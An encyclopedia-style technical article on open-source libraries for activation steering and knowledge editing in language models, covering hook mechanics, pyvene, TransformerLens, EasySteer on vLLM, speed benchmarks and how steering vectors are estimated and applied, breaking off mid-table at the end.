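# Open-source toolkits for comparing steering and editing methods

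## What steering and editing are, and why shared code was needed

Toolkits for steering and editing are open-source software libraries that researchers use to change how a language model behaves after training. Steering changes the numbers a model computes while it runs, while editing usually changes the numbers that make up the model. A toolkit puts several methods behind one interface, so users can swap one for another without rewriting the rest of the experiment. Some toolkits also supply tests and scoring. Most date from 2023 or later. University groups at Stanford, Zhejiang and Cardiff wrote many of them, and IBM Research and a few independent programmers wrote the rest.

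### Inside a running model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds a contribution to a token's vector rather than replacing it. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention first contributes information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately and adds its own contribution. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

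An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) writes it as h, with subscripts for the layer and the token's position. Activations change with the prompt and disappear when the run ends. Weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every prompt.

### Four ways to change behaviour

Suppose a researcher wants a model to sound more positive. The easiest method is prompting, which means putting an instruction such as "answer cheerfully" before the user's question. This needs no training, but small changes of wording can change the result. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* that prompting also lacks an explicit way to turn a behaviour up or down by degrees.

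Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the model's training on new examples, here a set of cheerful replies. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computing and can damage abilities the model already had. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) takes less computing. It keeps an original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA learns 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

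Knowledge editing changes what a model says about a chosen fact without retraining it, usually by altering a few weights. *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates it on a question about who is president of the US, with "Joe Biden" as the new answer. A good edit should also apply when the question is reworded, and should leave unrelated answers unchanged. Knowledge editing is poorly suited to making a model more positive, since no single fact makes a model gloomy. One could edit the answer to "How do you feel now?", but the model would probably sound much the same in the rest of its conversation.

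Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged, so removing the steering restores the original model. In *EasyEdit2*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) put the same question, "How do you feel now?", to Gemma-2-9B-it, a Google model with about nine billion weights. Without steering, it replied that as an AI it had no feelings. When steered towards positive sentiment, it replied, "As an AI, I am filled with joy!"

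*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, prompting and steering by comparing a model's weights to a landscape of possible behaviour. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, a prompt moves the starting point, and steering deflects the model's path across it.

Papers use the terms "steering" and "editing" differently. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) calls all of these methods steering and sorts them by whether they act on the input, the weights, the internal state, or the decoding step that turns probabilities into text. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) treats activation steering as the main part of representation engineering, a slightly wider field that also includes some methods that modify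 weights. The subtitle of the EasyEdit2 paper calls EasyEdit2 a steering framework "for editing" models, though the framework edits no weights.

### The steering equation

The simplest form of activation steering is one addition:

h' = h + αv

Here h is an activation, usually from the residual stream, and h' is what the later layers receive in its place. The steering vector v is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a concept. The steering strength α is a number that multiplies v before the addition. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it.

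Suppose a toy model's activations have only three numbers. Its average activation is (3, 1, 0) on cheerful texts and (1, 2, 0) on gloomy texts. Subtracting the second from the first gives v = (2, −1, 0). If the model computes h = (1, 1, 4) for some token, adding v at a strength of 0.5 gives (2, 0.5, 4), and adding it at a strength of −0.5 gives (0, 1.5, 4). The third number does not change because its average is the same for cheerful and gloomy texts.

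This recipe, which subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive ones, is called difference in means, or DiffMean. The examples often come in contrastive pairs, two texts that differ in the target behaviour and as little else as possible. Willison's *Representation Engineering* explains the idea with the pair "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad". Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the activation differences over many pairs and adds the result to the model's activations during generation.

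A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides directions without any pairs. It is a separate network that learns, without labels, to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set, each with its own direction. A language model then writes a short description of each feature based on the texts that activate it. If a feature is described as "joyful language", the researcher can use its direction as v, but this relies on the description being right.

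Choosing α is harder than it looks from the equation. The documentation of repeng, a small library by the programmer Theia Vogel, includes a vector that contrasts being high on psychedelic drugs with being sober. Vogel applies it to Mistral-7B and asks the model for a one-sentence pitch for a television show. At a strength of −2.2, the pitch is earnest and about a young journalist. At 1, it includes vibrant colours and psychedelic adventures. At 2.2, it starts well and then turns into a very long string of the letter o.

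Steering can also produce the intended trait and still make the answer worse. When a model steered with a happiness vector from EasySteer had to comfort someone whose dog had died, it described losing a pet as "a very special and joyful occasion". That reply would get a perfect score on a test that counted only cheerful words.

### Why separate code was a problem

Code for the early methods mostly came with the papers that proposed them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) complain in *pyvene* that such libraries were often tied to a single project and hard to extend, maintain or share. Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens in 2022 after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, similarly complained that there was plenty of open-source software for using or training models but very little for examining their internals.

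Steering Vectors' *About* page, for example, explains why its developers wrote another library. The official code for CAA, and for the 2023 paper that named representation engineering, replaced layers of the model with custom wrappers. Anyone who wanted to try either method on a different model had to write a new wrapper for each type of layer. The steering-vectors library instead uses hooks, which are functions that attach to parts of the model and read or overwrite their output during a run without changing the model's structure.

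Rewriting wrappers took time, but the more serious problem was that results from different papers could not be compared. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that differences in implementation and task settings hindered direct comparison of editing methods. In January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues wrote in *AxBench* that there was still no benchmark directly comparing the main steering proposals.

Differences in scoring alone can make results impossible to compare. In the EasyEdit2 experiments, the positivity score is the percentage of outputs that a sentiment classifier labels positive, and CAA scores 72.76 on Gemma-2-9B. AxBench uses an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's outputs. The judge gives each output separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well the concept comes through, for relevance and for fluency. Neither benchmark's scale can be converted into the other's.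 Tests of knowledge editing often use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens in place of its own output and checks whether it gets the next token right. This is easier than producing the answer unaided.

Wehner and colleagues reviewed more than 130 papers to find out which methods work best, but often could not tell because unbiased comparisons were missing. Two papers had found SAE features better for steering than vectors from contrasting examples, while another had found the reverse. Several papers that proposed optimising a vector towards desired outputs reported that this worked better than deriving one from the activations, but the papers that proposed deriving it from activations had not run the comparison. The results were clearer for ways of turning contrasting activations into a vector, where DiffMean performed best in six of the seven papers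 that compared them.

Comparisons with prompting have produced conflicting results. In those that Wehner and colleagues collected, representation engineering tended to control behaviour better than prompting or fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues found the opposite in AxBench, one of the works that the survey covers, which tests every method on the same concepts with the same judge. On two Gemma models, prompting beat all the steering methods they tested, and fine-tuning came second. Both findings can be accurate, since the survey also covers other concepts and models. But whether a method beats prompting depends heavily on how good the prompt is, and researchers publishing a new steering method have little reason to look hard for the best prompt.

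Prompting is a baseline here, meaning a standard method that researchers compare new methods against. EasyEdit2 and several other papers also use "baseline" for the unmodified model, which is much easier to beat.

The toolkits have reduced these problems but not solved them. In April 2026, Ostermann and colleagues still described steering as relying on custom implementations and manual tuning. In October, Yang and colleagues found that existing benchmarks covered side effects and robustness only piecemeal, and released their own suite, which contains 23 methods.

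### The main toolkits

The libraries differ in how much of an experiment they handle. Some, such as TransformerLens, baukit and pyvene, only let the user read and overwrite activations, and the user supplies the steering method, although pyvene also has interventions with trainable parameters. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) is a plug-in that does the same inside vLLM, a popular engine for running models quickly.

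The libraries repeng and *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) also implement steering methods. Given a set of opposed statements, repeng produces a steering vector. Dialz adds ready-made datasets, visualisation and a module that scores how closely a text's activations align with a steering vector. That module does not grade the steered answers, so Dialz is a library of methods like repeng, not a benchmark.

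The most complete libraries run the comparison too. In AI Steerability 360, one component defines a task with its data and metrics, and another runs several methods on the task and can sweep a setting such as strength. The AxBench code, which uses pyvene for its interventions, also runs comparisons.

Newcomers easily confuse EasyEdit and EasyEdit2, which share a name and a code repository. EasyEdit is for knowledge editing, which makes a fixed change to a particular piece of knowledge. EasyEdit2 is for steering, which intervenes only while the model runs. The user can adjust the strength of the intervention, and the target can be more abstract than a fact, such as sentiment or the way a model reasons. Xu and colleagues summarize the difference as permanent versus temporary, which slightly oversimplifies it. EasyEdit includes IKE, which places the new fact in the prompt and changes no weights,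 and one EasyEdit2 demonstration changes the model's answer about who is president.

The table lists the toolkits roughly in order of appearance. The date for repeng is that of the first release on piwheels' *repeng* page, and most of the other dates are those of the accompanying papers.

| Date | Toolkit | Kind | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | TransformerLens | Intervenes only | Reverse-engineering what a model has learned, by caching and changing its activations |
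| 2022 | baukit | Intervenes only | Quick tracing and editing of activations in research prototypes |
| August 2023 | EasyEdit, by Wang and colleagues | Methods and benchmarks | Changing single facts and testing the result |
| January 2024 | repeng | Methods | Making a steering vector in under a minute |
| 2024 | Steering Vectors | Methods | Training and applying steering vectors on many Hugging Face models |
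| March 2024 | pyvene, by Wu and colleagues | Intervenes only | Describing complex interventions in a form that others can reload |
| January 2025 | AxBench, by Wu and colleagues | Methods and benchmarks | Comparing steering with prompting and fine-tuning on the same concepts |
| April 2025 | EasyEdit2, by Xu and colleagues | Methods and benchmarks | Adjustable steering with little code |
| July 2025 | Dialz, by Siddique and colleagues | Methods | Building contrastive datasets, and seeing which tokens match a vector |
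| September 2025 | EasySteer, by Xu and colleagues | Methods | Fast steering on top of vLLM |
| March 2026 | AI Steerability 360, by Miehling and colleagues | Methods and benchmarks | Combining and comparing controls on input, weights, activations and decoding |

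## How a library changes activations in a running model

Most of these libraries work on models written in PyTorch, a Python framework for neural networks. A PyTorch model consists of modules, pieces of code that usually have their own weights and often contain smaller modules. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, the path `model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj` refers to the last weight matrix in layer 16's MLP. A program can attach a hook to the input or output of any module.

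### One intervention, step by step

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "The truth is the" and set three activations in layer 16's MLP to 10. The model then produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth".

Changing a module's input takes six lines of plain PyTorch. The program looks up the module by its path and defines a function that writes 10 into places 394, 5490 and 8929 of the input, for the last token only. It attaches the function as a hook and runs the model as usual. PyTorch calls the function just before the module runs, so everything before the module is unaffected, while the module uses the altered numbers and every later layer builds on the result. The program then removes the hook so that it doesn't affect the next prompt.

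Activation steering usually hooks a whole layer instead. The hook takes the layer's output h, computes h + αv and passes that on.

Hooks get more complicated when the model generates more than one token. The model typically runs once over the whole prompt and then once for each new token, and the hook fires every time. "The last token" means the end of the prompt in the first run and the newest token of the answer in later runs. A hook that should steer only the answer has to track whether the model is processing the prompt or generating the answer.

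### How pyvene describes an intervention

Users of pyvene describe the change they want in a Python dictionary, and the library supplies the hooks. The dictionary's main entries are the layer, the component and the intervention type. The component is a part of the layer, such as `mlp_output`, or `block_output` for the residual stream as it leaves the layer. The intervention type determines what happens to the activation there. `VanillaIntervention` replaces it with another value, `AdditionIntervention` adds a value to it, and `CollectIntervention` only reads it. To apply the steering equation, users choose `AdditionIntervention` on `block_output` and supply αv as the value to add. Users can also write new types, and Wu and colleagues show a short one that multiplies the activation by 0.3.

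The pyvene library uses this dictionary to build an `IntervenableModel`, which is the original model with getter hooks that save activations and setter hooks that overwrite them.

The paper's first example uses GPT-2 and the prompt "The capital of Spain is". The dictionary specifies the MLP output of layer 0. When running the model, the user also gives a token position (3), a list of dimensions (10, 11 and 12) and their new values (all zero). pyvene then overwrites those three dimensions at that token and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. A comment in the code describes position 3 as the third token, but Python counts from zero, so the change affects the fourth token, "Spain". This mistake is easy to make and hard to notice because the model still runs and gives an answer.

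A library needs a getter when the new value comes from another text. In an interchange intervention, pyvene runs the model on "The capital of Italy is", and a getter saves the activation at a chosen place. pyvene then runs the model on "The capital of Spain is", and a setter puts the saved activation in the same place. If the answer changes from Madrid to Rome, that place carried information about the country.

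A library can swap several activations at once. Wu and colleagues take the activation for "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the one for "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is", and put both into a run on "The capital of Spain is". "Italian" is then among the model's five most likely next words. They get the same result by chaining the swaps, so that the second takes its activation from a run the first has already changed.

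pyvene can also intervene at every step of generation. In one demonstration, it steers TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, by adding GPT-style word vectors for "happy" or "sad" to the MLP output of every layer at a strength of 0.3.

A recurrent model processes a text by calling the same module once per time step, so an ordinary hook would fire at every step. pyvene keeps a counter for each hook and acts only at the step the user chose.

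### Interventions with trainable parameters

The user does not always know which direction in the activation matters. pyvene can learn one, using a method called distributed alignment search (DAS). In the simplest case DAS looks for a single direction r, with length 1, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along it:

h' = h + (r·s − r·h)r

Here h is the activation for the Spanish prompt and s is the activation for the Italian one. The product r·h measures how far h extends along r. The equation replaces this amount with r·s and leaves the part of h at right angles to r unchanged. Training starts with a random r and adjusts it to make the model more likely to answer "Rome" after the replacement. The model's own weights can stay fixed.

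Wu and colleagues compared DAS with a linear probe, a simple classifier that only reads activations. They gave Pythia-6.9B, an open model, sentences such as "Sarah walked because she" and looked for where it represents the gender of the name. The probe reached 100% accuracy at almost every layer and token, but DAS found far fewer places where a swap changed the pronoun. The model used the gender information in only some of the places where the probe could read it, so a probe's high accuracy is weak evidence that a direction will work for steering.

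### What the saved configuration contains

One command saves a pyvene model and can upload it to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models. Someone else can then load the model with the same hooks and any learned directions.

The saved version may not contain the whole experiment, though. In the GPT-2 example, the token position, the dimensions and the zeros are passed as arguments at run time rather than stored in the dictionary. pyvene can store a constant value, such as a steering vector, in the dictionary, but whoever loads the model still has to know which tokens to apply it to. If the experiment uses a custom intervention type, they also need the Python code that defines it.

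### Interventions written as code

In most other libraries, including baukit, the user writes the intervention as code. TransformerLens names places in the model, and the user passes it a name and a function to apply there. With NNsight, the user opens a block of code and writes assignments inside it as if the activations were ordinary variables, which shortens the "truth" example from six lines to three.

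Wu and colleagues object that complex interventions in such libraries require a lot of expertise and code, and that a dictionary is easier to share. But code can express anything PyTorch can compute, so users don't have to wait for the library to add a suitable type.

NNsight's design avoids part of the objection. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NNsight records the code in the block as a graph of operations before running it, marking which activations the experiment reads and which it overwrites. The user can save the graph as JSON, a standard text format, and compare versions or send it to another computer. The graph must not contain loops, so an experiment cannot use an activation from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run.

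The same group runs NDIF, a service that executes these graphs on large models it has already loaded, so several researchers can share one copy of a model they could not host themselves. The two styles can be combined, since pyvene can run on top of NNsight.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed an interchange intervention on 32 sentences in four libraries. The choice of library made little difference on Llama-3.1-8B, where all four took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds, but TransformerLens was nearly three times slower than the others on GPT2-XL. TransformerLens also took much longer to load the weights for all three models tested, probably because it converts them to its own format first.

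### Whether TransformerLens changes the activations

That conversion could be a problem for anyone who computes a steering vector in TransformerLens and applies it in another library. Before version 3.0, released in April 2026, TransformerLens changed some activations by default. Its recommended loader no longer does.

The old loader, `HookedTransformer`, was a separate implementation of the transformer, and the developers had to fit every supported model into it. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls any divergence from the Hugging Face version "a latent source of bugs". Even if the implementations had matched exactly, the activations would have differed, because the loader also rewrote the weights to make them easier to interpret.

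Two of the rewrites depend on LayerNorm, which GPT-2 applies whenever part of the model reads from the residual stream. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. The old loader folded the learned weights and biases into the next matrix, which changes the activation between LayerNorm and that matrix but not the model's output.

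The other rewrite affects the residual stream. LayerNorm always subtracts the mean, so the mean never influences the output, as TransformerLens's *further comments* explain. The loader therefore removed the mean from everything that layers write to the stream. For example, where the Hugging Face model has (1, 1, 4), with a mean of 2, the processed model has (−1, −1, 2), and LayerNorm turns both into the same vector.

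The steering vector (2, −1, 0) from the earlier example would become roughly (1.67, −1.33, −0.33). Adding either version at the same strength has the same effect on a model with LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean and so removes the difference between them. But their lengths differ (2.24 and 2.16), so if the code first scales the vector to length 1, the processed version steers about 3.5% more strongly. Processing can also change an activation's measured length or its angle to a steering vector.

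Llama, Qwen and Gemma models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean. Centring would change what these models compute, so it has to stay off. Folding alone does not change the residual stream.

The old loader also shifted the final scores for all possible next tokens by a constant, which does not change the probabilities. It put a special beginning-of-text token before most prompts by default, because attention heads often use the first position as a fallback and lose information about the token there. A comparison with Hugging Face code that doesn't add this token would show different activations even with all the weight processing turned off.

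The new loader, `TransformerBridge`, keeps the Hugging Face model and attaches hooks to it. Anyone who needs the old behaviour can call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, most code written for the old loader assumes the weights have been processed, so moving an old experiment to version 3 without that call can change its results.

### What the inference engine changes

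Most steering libraries use Hugging Face Transformers as their inference engine, the software that runs a trained model. It executes the model's Python code one operation at a time, which is slow but convenient for hooks because other code can run between any two modules.

vLLM is much faster, partly because of two techniques that get in the way of hooks. The first is continuous batching. A GPU is most efficient when it processes many texts together, but in a fixed batch the short answers finish early and leave their places idle until the longest one is done. vLLM puts together a new batch at every step, so a waiting request can take a free place immediately. To do this it lines up the tokens from all requests in one long list, some from new prompts and some from half-finished answers.

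A hook written for Transformers is designed to receive separate texts, but here it receives this list. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) takes the last row of the list to get the last token. This is correct for one request, but with several requests in the batch, it would return the last token of only one of them.

The second technique is the CUDA graph. Normally the CPU launches every small operation on the GPU, which takes time. vLLM records the whole sequence once and replays it without involving the CPU. A Python hook is not part of the recording, so it does not run during the replay. The simplest solution is to turn the graphs off and accept a slower engine.

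vLLM also stores the residual stream differently. It keeps a layer's latest output and the running total in separate tensors, so the hook in *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, edits their sum. For plain addition this makes no difference, because adding αv to either part changes the total by αv. A method that rotates the activation or rescales it would go wrong if it worked on only one part.

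Hooks cannot access some values. For example, fast attention code never writes the full table of attention scores to the GPU's main memory. PASTA, a method in AI Steerability 360, steers by changing those scores, so the example code in Miehling and colleagues' paper switches to a slower form of attention.

### How EasySteer works inside vLLM

EasySteer puts a wrapper around each decoder layer (one full layer of the transformer). The wrapper runs the layer, extracts the activation from its output, applies the steering method and returns the result in the original format. When vLLM loads a model, EasySteer finds the layers to wrap by using a list of decoder layer names from different models. Users therefore do not have to write a wrapper for each new model, as they did with the official CAA code.

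EasySteer also tells the wrapper which tokens it is processing, by adding this information to the data that vLLM passes along during a run. Users can then steer only the prompt, only the answer, or only certain tokens. One example applies its vectors only at the blank lines between steps of a model's reasoning. If several vectors apply to the same token, the user chooses whether to add them up or give one priority. New steering methods use a common interface, so adding one does not require changing the wrapper.

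### The speed test

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) compared the speed of EasySteer with that of three other libraries. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on an Nvidia A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory. Each library steered all 28 layers at every token while the model solved maths problems. The steering vectors contained only zeros so that answers would be the same length in every library. The test therefore measures speed, not whether the steering works.

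The table gives the results, in tokens per second, for answers of up to 2,048 tokens.

| Library | Engine | One prompt at a time | In batches | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | vLLM | 67.8 | 7,563 | Continuous |
| EasySteer | vLLM | 56.8 | 7,074 | Continuous |
| pyreft | Transformers | 27.9 | 653 | 256 |
| repeng | Transformers | 34.7 | 317 | 64 |
| EasyEdit2 | Transformers | 33.9 | Not supported | None |

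With batched prompts, EasySteer was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft, a library for learned interventions, and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, which are the figures in the paper's abstract. With one prompt at a time, it was only about 2.0 times as fast as pyreft and 1.6 times as fast as repeng.

Most of the headline speedup therefore comes from batching. Going from single prompts to batches made repeng about 9 times faster, pyreft 23 times and EasySteer 124 times. A researcher who tries steering vectors in a chat window would notice a modest improvement, while one who generates ten thousand answers would save hours. The advantage may also differ for larger models, which leave less memory for big batches. The test does not include Transformers without steering, so it cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from the engine and how much from each library's hooks.

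Steering appears to slow EasySteer only slightly, since its batched speed is 6.5% below that of plain vLLM. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) compared several tools with vLLM in its default configuration, including CUDA graphs, and found much larger slowdowns. Steering a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B increased the average wait between tokens by 154% in NNsight and 443% in TransformerLens, and EasySteer's general mode gave similar results.

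The two findings probably differ because of the baseline. EasySteer's sample code turns CUDA graphs off, and 68 tokens per second is slow for such a small model on that GPU, so the plain vLLM in the first test was probably running without them too. In that case, the 6.5% includes only the slowdown from steering, not the slowdown from turning off the graphs.

EasySteer has since added a mode that works with CUDA graphs. Blum and colleagues found that adding a single vector in this mode slows inference about as little as it does in OrigaMI, their own system, which builds interventions into the graph. Single-layer steering in OrigaMI caused a 1.2% slowdown. More complex interventions in EasySteer still have to run outside the graph, which reduces throughput by up to 39%.

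### Why speed matters for research

Slow text generation limits which experiments researchers can run. Steering can damage abilities unrelated to its target, and researchers can check for this by running the steered model on a large general test. Miehling and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions. They concede that AI Steerability 360 has to generate steered text through Transformers, which is slow enough that larger experiments can become impractical.

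If a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning for each MMLU question, or seven million tokens in all, the exam takes about 17 minutes at EasySteer's batched speed and about six hours at repeng's. Testing ten steering strengths would take less than three hours with EasySteer and two and a half days with repeng. Researchers with slow hooks are likely to test fewer strengths or use a smaller exam, and they can then fail to detect a slight loss of ability if the exam is too small.

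Miehling and colleagues hope to solve this by supporting vLLM Hook, another IBM project. Like pyvene, it takes a description of the intervention, in this case a configuration file that gives the steering method, the layers, the strength and the location of the vector. Users can override these settings for a single request. Since version 1 (*vLLM Hook v1*), it has built the steering into vLLM's CUDA graphs by default. It still accepts ordinary PyTorch hooks, but they run only with the graphs turned off.

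## How toolkits compute and apply a steering vector

The steering equation, h' = h + αv, leaves several implementation decisions open. Miehling and colleagues organize these decisions by dividing any activation steering method into four parts. An estimator computes the vector from data. A selector picks the layer or the attention head (one of several units that run in parallel within a layer's attention). A transform applies the vector to the activation, and a gate controls whether the transform runs at each step.

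AI Steerability 360 builds three methods from these parts: CAA, activation addition (ActAdd), and inference-time intervention (ITI). ActAdd predates CAA and needs only a single pair of prompts. ITI is a 2023 method for making answers more truthful.

| Part | CAA | ActAdd | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | Average difference over many pairs | Difference within one pair, kept separate for each token | A probe and a shift for every attention head |
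| Selector | One layer | One layer | The heads with the most accurate probes |
| Transform | Adds the vector to the residual stream | Adds the vectors to the residual stream | Adds a vector to each selected head |
| Gate | Always open | Always open | Always open |

ActAdd's gate is always open, but the method steers only during the first forward pass, when the model processes the prompt. This is because its estimator produces one vector per token position, and these vectors line up with positions in the prompt. The estimator, as well as the gate, therefore determines when steering happens.

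### The estimator

Most estimators compare texts that show a concept with texts that don't, so the steering vector depends on how the examples are written. Dialz can generate pairs by putting "filled with love" or "filled with hate" after "Act as if you are extremely" and ending both texts with the same sentence opening. Any difference between their final activations must then come from the earlier instruction.

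CAA uses multiple-choice questions with the answers A and B, and reads the activation at the answer letter. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for side effects of steering, converts all its CAA data to this format. A harmful request becomes the question "Is the following instruction harmful?", with yes and no as the choices. The benchmark's code shuffles which letter stands for which answer. If the positive answer were always A, the vector would also contain the difference between writing A and writing B.

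Given such examples, difference in means is the simplest estimator:

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Here μ⁺ is the average activation on the positive examples and μ⁻ is the average on the negative ones. Siddique and colleagues write the formula for Dialz differently. They subtract within each pair and then average the differences:

v = (1/n) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

CAA and the DiffMean method in AxBench compute the same vector when given the same tokens, because subtracting before averaging gives the same result as subtracting afterward. They therefore differ mainly in which tokens they average. CAA uses one token from each text, while DiffMean uses every token.

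The other common estimator is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Given differences d₁ to dₙ with mean d̄, standard PCA looks for the vector w of length 1 that maximises

Σ (w · (dᵢ − d̄))²

Subtracting d̄ is called centring. Uncentred PCA skips this step and maximises Σ (w · dᵢ)² instead. Centring matters because d̄ is the vector that difference in means returns.

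For example, suppose each activation has two numbers, and the positive examples (3, 1) and (5, 1) are paired with the negative examples (1, 0) and (1, 2). The differences are (2, 1) and (4, −1), and their mean is (3, 0). Centring subtracts this mean and leaves (−1, 1) and (1, −1), which lie on a diagonal line.

| Estimator | Vector | Angle to the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (3, 0) | 0° |
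| Uncentred PCA on the differences | (0.99, −0.11) | 6° |
| Centred PCA on the differences | (0.71, −0.71) | 45° |
| Centred PCA on all four activations | (1, 0) | 0° |

PCA on differences also depends on how the examples are paired. Swapping the two negative examples changes the differences to (2, −1) and (4, 1). Their mean is still (3, 0), but centred PCA now gives (0.71, 0.71), at a right angle to its earlier result. Uncentred PCA changes only from (0.99, −0.11) to (0.99, 0.11).

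Centred PCA can still find the concept's direction if some pairs express the concept strongly and others weakly, because the differences then vary along that direction. It fails when the differences vary more along another direction.

The worst case is a dataset with the same positive prompt in every pair. The positive activation is then constant, so centring removes it completely and leaves only the variation among the negative examples. bamdad reports in *Two bugs in repeng* that repeng's `pca_diff` method has this problem. With a constant positive prompt, its vector matched the first principal component of the negatives alone at every layer. bamdad makes no claim about repeng's usual datasets, in which the positive prompts vary.

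IBM's *Activation Steering* library, released with a paper on conditional steering, had a centring bug. Its documentation lists a fix from July 2025 and recommends the `pca_pairwise` method for results closer to the paper's.

A variant's name does not reliably show which version a library computes. The EasySteer paper by Xu and colleagues describes two variants, "Center PCA" and "Diff PCA". Center PCA subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, leaving half the difference and its negative. These always average to zero, so centring them again changes nothing, and the result is the same as uncentred PCA on the differences. Diff PCA runs a PCA routine directly on the differences. It loses the mean difference if that routine subtracts the mean, as most standard ones do, even though its name does not mention centring.

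The formula for Dialz is uncentred, and Siddique and colleagues describe it as building on linear artificial tomography (LAT), a method from the 2023 representation engineering paper. LAT in SteeringSafety works differently. It pools all the activations, ignores their labels and matches them into random pairs (aₖ, bₖ). It then scales each difference to length 1 and takes the first principal component:

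v = PC₁ of the vectors (aₖ − bₖ) / ‖aₖ − bₖ‖

Scaling stops a few very large differences from dominating the result. But about half the random pairs contain two examples from the same class, and their difference carries little information about the concept. To compensate, LAT uses prompts that instruct the model to consider how much of the concept a text contains, which should make the concept a major source of variation even without labels. Centring is also less of a problem, since differences taken in random order average about zero in a large dataset.

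PCA and LAT leave the sign of the vector undetermined. If w maximises the variance, so does −w, and with the wrong sign, a vector meant to make a model happier would make it gloomier. EasySteer compares the average projections of the positive and negative examples onto the vector, and flips the vector if the positive average is lower. SteeringSafety's PCA flips it if the positive example has the lower projection in most pairs. These rules can disagree. If the positive example's projection is higher by 1 in two pairs and lower by 5 in a third, EasySteer flips the vector and SteeringSafety keeps it.

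For LAT, SteeringSafety applies its majority rule to the random differences, but these don't indicate which end of the direction represents the concept. The search for a steering strength therefore has to include negative values. In the standard tests on extrinsic hallucination (made-up facts), the search selected a negative strength for LAT on all three main models.

Two of EasySteer's estimators use neither averages nor principal components. One trains a linear probe to separate positive from negative examples and uses the probe's weights as v. The other takes v from an SAE. The user searches the written descriptions of the SAE's features for a concept and picks feature k. Then v is column k of the SAE's decoder matrix, which turns features back into activations.

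### The selector

In many experiments, a researcher selects the layer by hand. To test EasyEdit2, Xu and colleagues chose layer 24 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, both about 57% of the way through the model. They recommend middle-to-late layers in general. Automatic search for the best settings is still a planned feature in AI Steerability 360.

Siu and colleagues use a grid search to choose the layer and strength automatically. They try every second layer between 25% and 80% of the model's depth. For methods that add a vector, they combine each layer with whole-number strengths from −3 to 3 and keep the combination that scores best on validation data. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so they test about nine layers and up to 63 combinations. Methods that remove a direction have no strength to vary, so the search covers only about nine settings. Testing more settings raises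 the chance of finding a good one, and also of choosing one that scored well on the validation data by luck, but the final scores come from separate test examples.

The search can pick very different layers for different methods, even with the same model and goal. To reduce explicit bias in Llama-3.1-8B, it selected layer 8 for CAA and LAT, layer 12 for PCA, and layers 16 and 18 for two methods that remove a direction. A comparison that used the same layer for every method would favor some methods over others.

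SteeringSafety also filters out settings that change the model too much on ordinary instructions. It measures the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log (p(t) / q(t))

The sum is over all possible next tokens t, and p and q are the two sets of probabilities. The code discards any setting whose average exceeds 0.1. For one method on Gemma-2-2B, no setting for suppressing refusals passed, so Siu and colleagues excluded that experiment. A toolkit without this filter might have selected a stronger vector and reported a success.

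ITI selects attention heads instead of whole layers. It trains a probe on each head, ranks the heads by probe accuracy and steers the top-ranked ones. But the pyvene experiment on gendered names showed that an accurate probe does not guarantee that steering in the same place will work.

The same layer number can refer to different places in different toolkits. SteeringSafety reads activations at the input to a layer, while other code often hooks the output. The input to layer 15 is the output of layer 14, so a layer number copied from one library to another may be off by one.

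### The transform

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, whatever its value was before. Directional ablation instead removes the part of the activation that lies along the vector. With v scaled to length 1, the formula is:

h' = h − (v·h)v

Affine ablation also removes this part, but replaces it with the average value from the negative examples:

h' = h − (v·h)v + (v·μ⁻)v

The worked example shows the difference. There v is (1, 0) after scaling, and the negative examples average (1, 1).

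| Transform | (3, 1) becomes | (5, 1) becomes |
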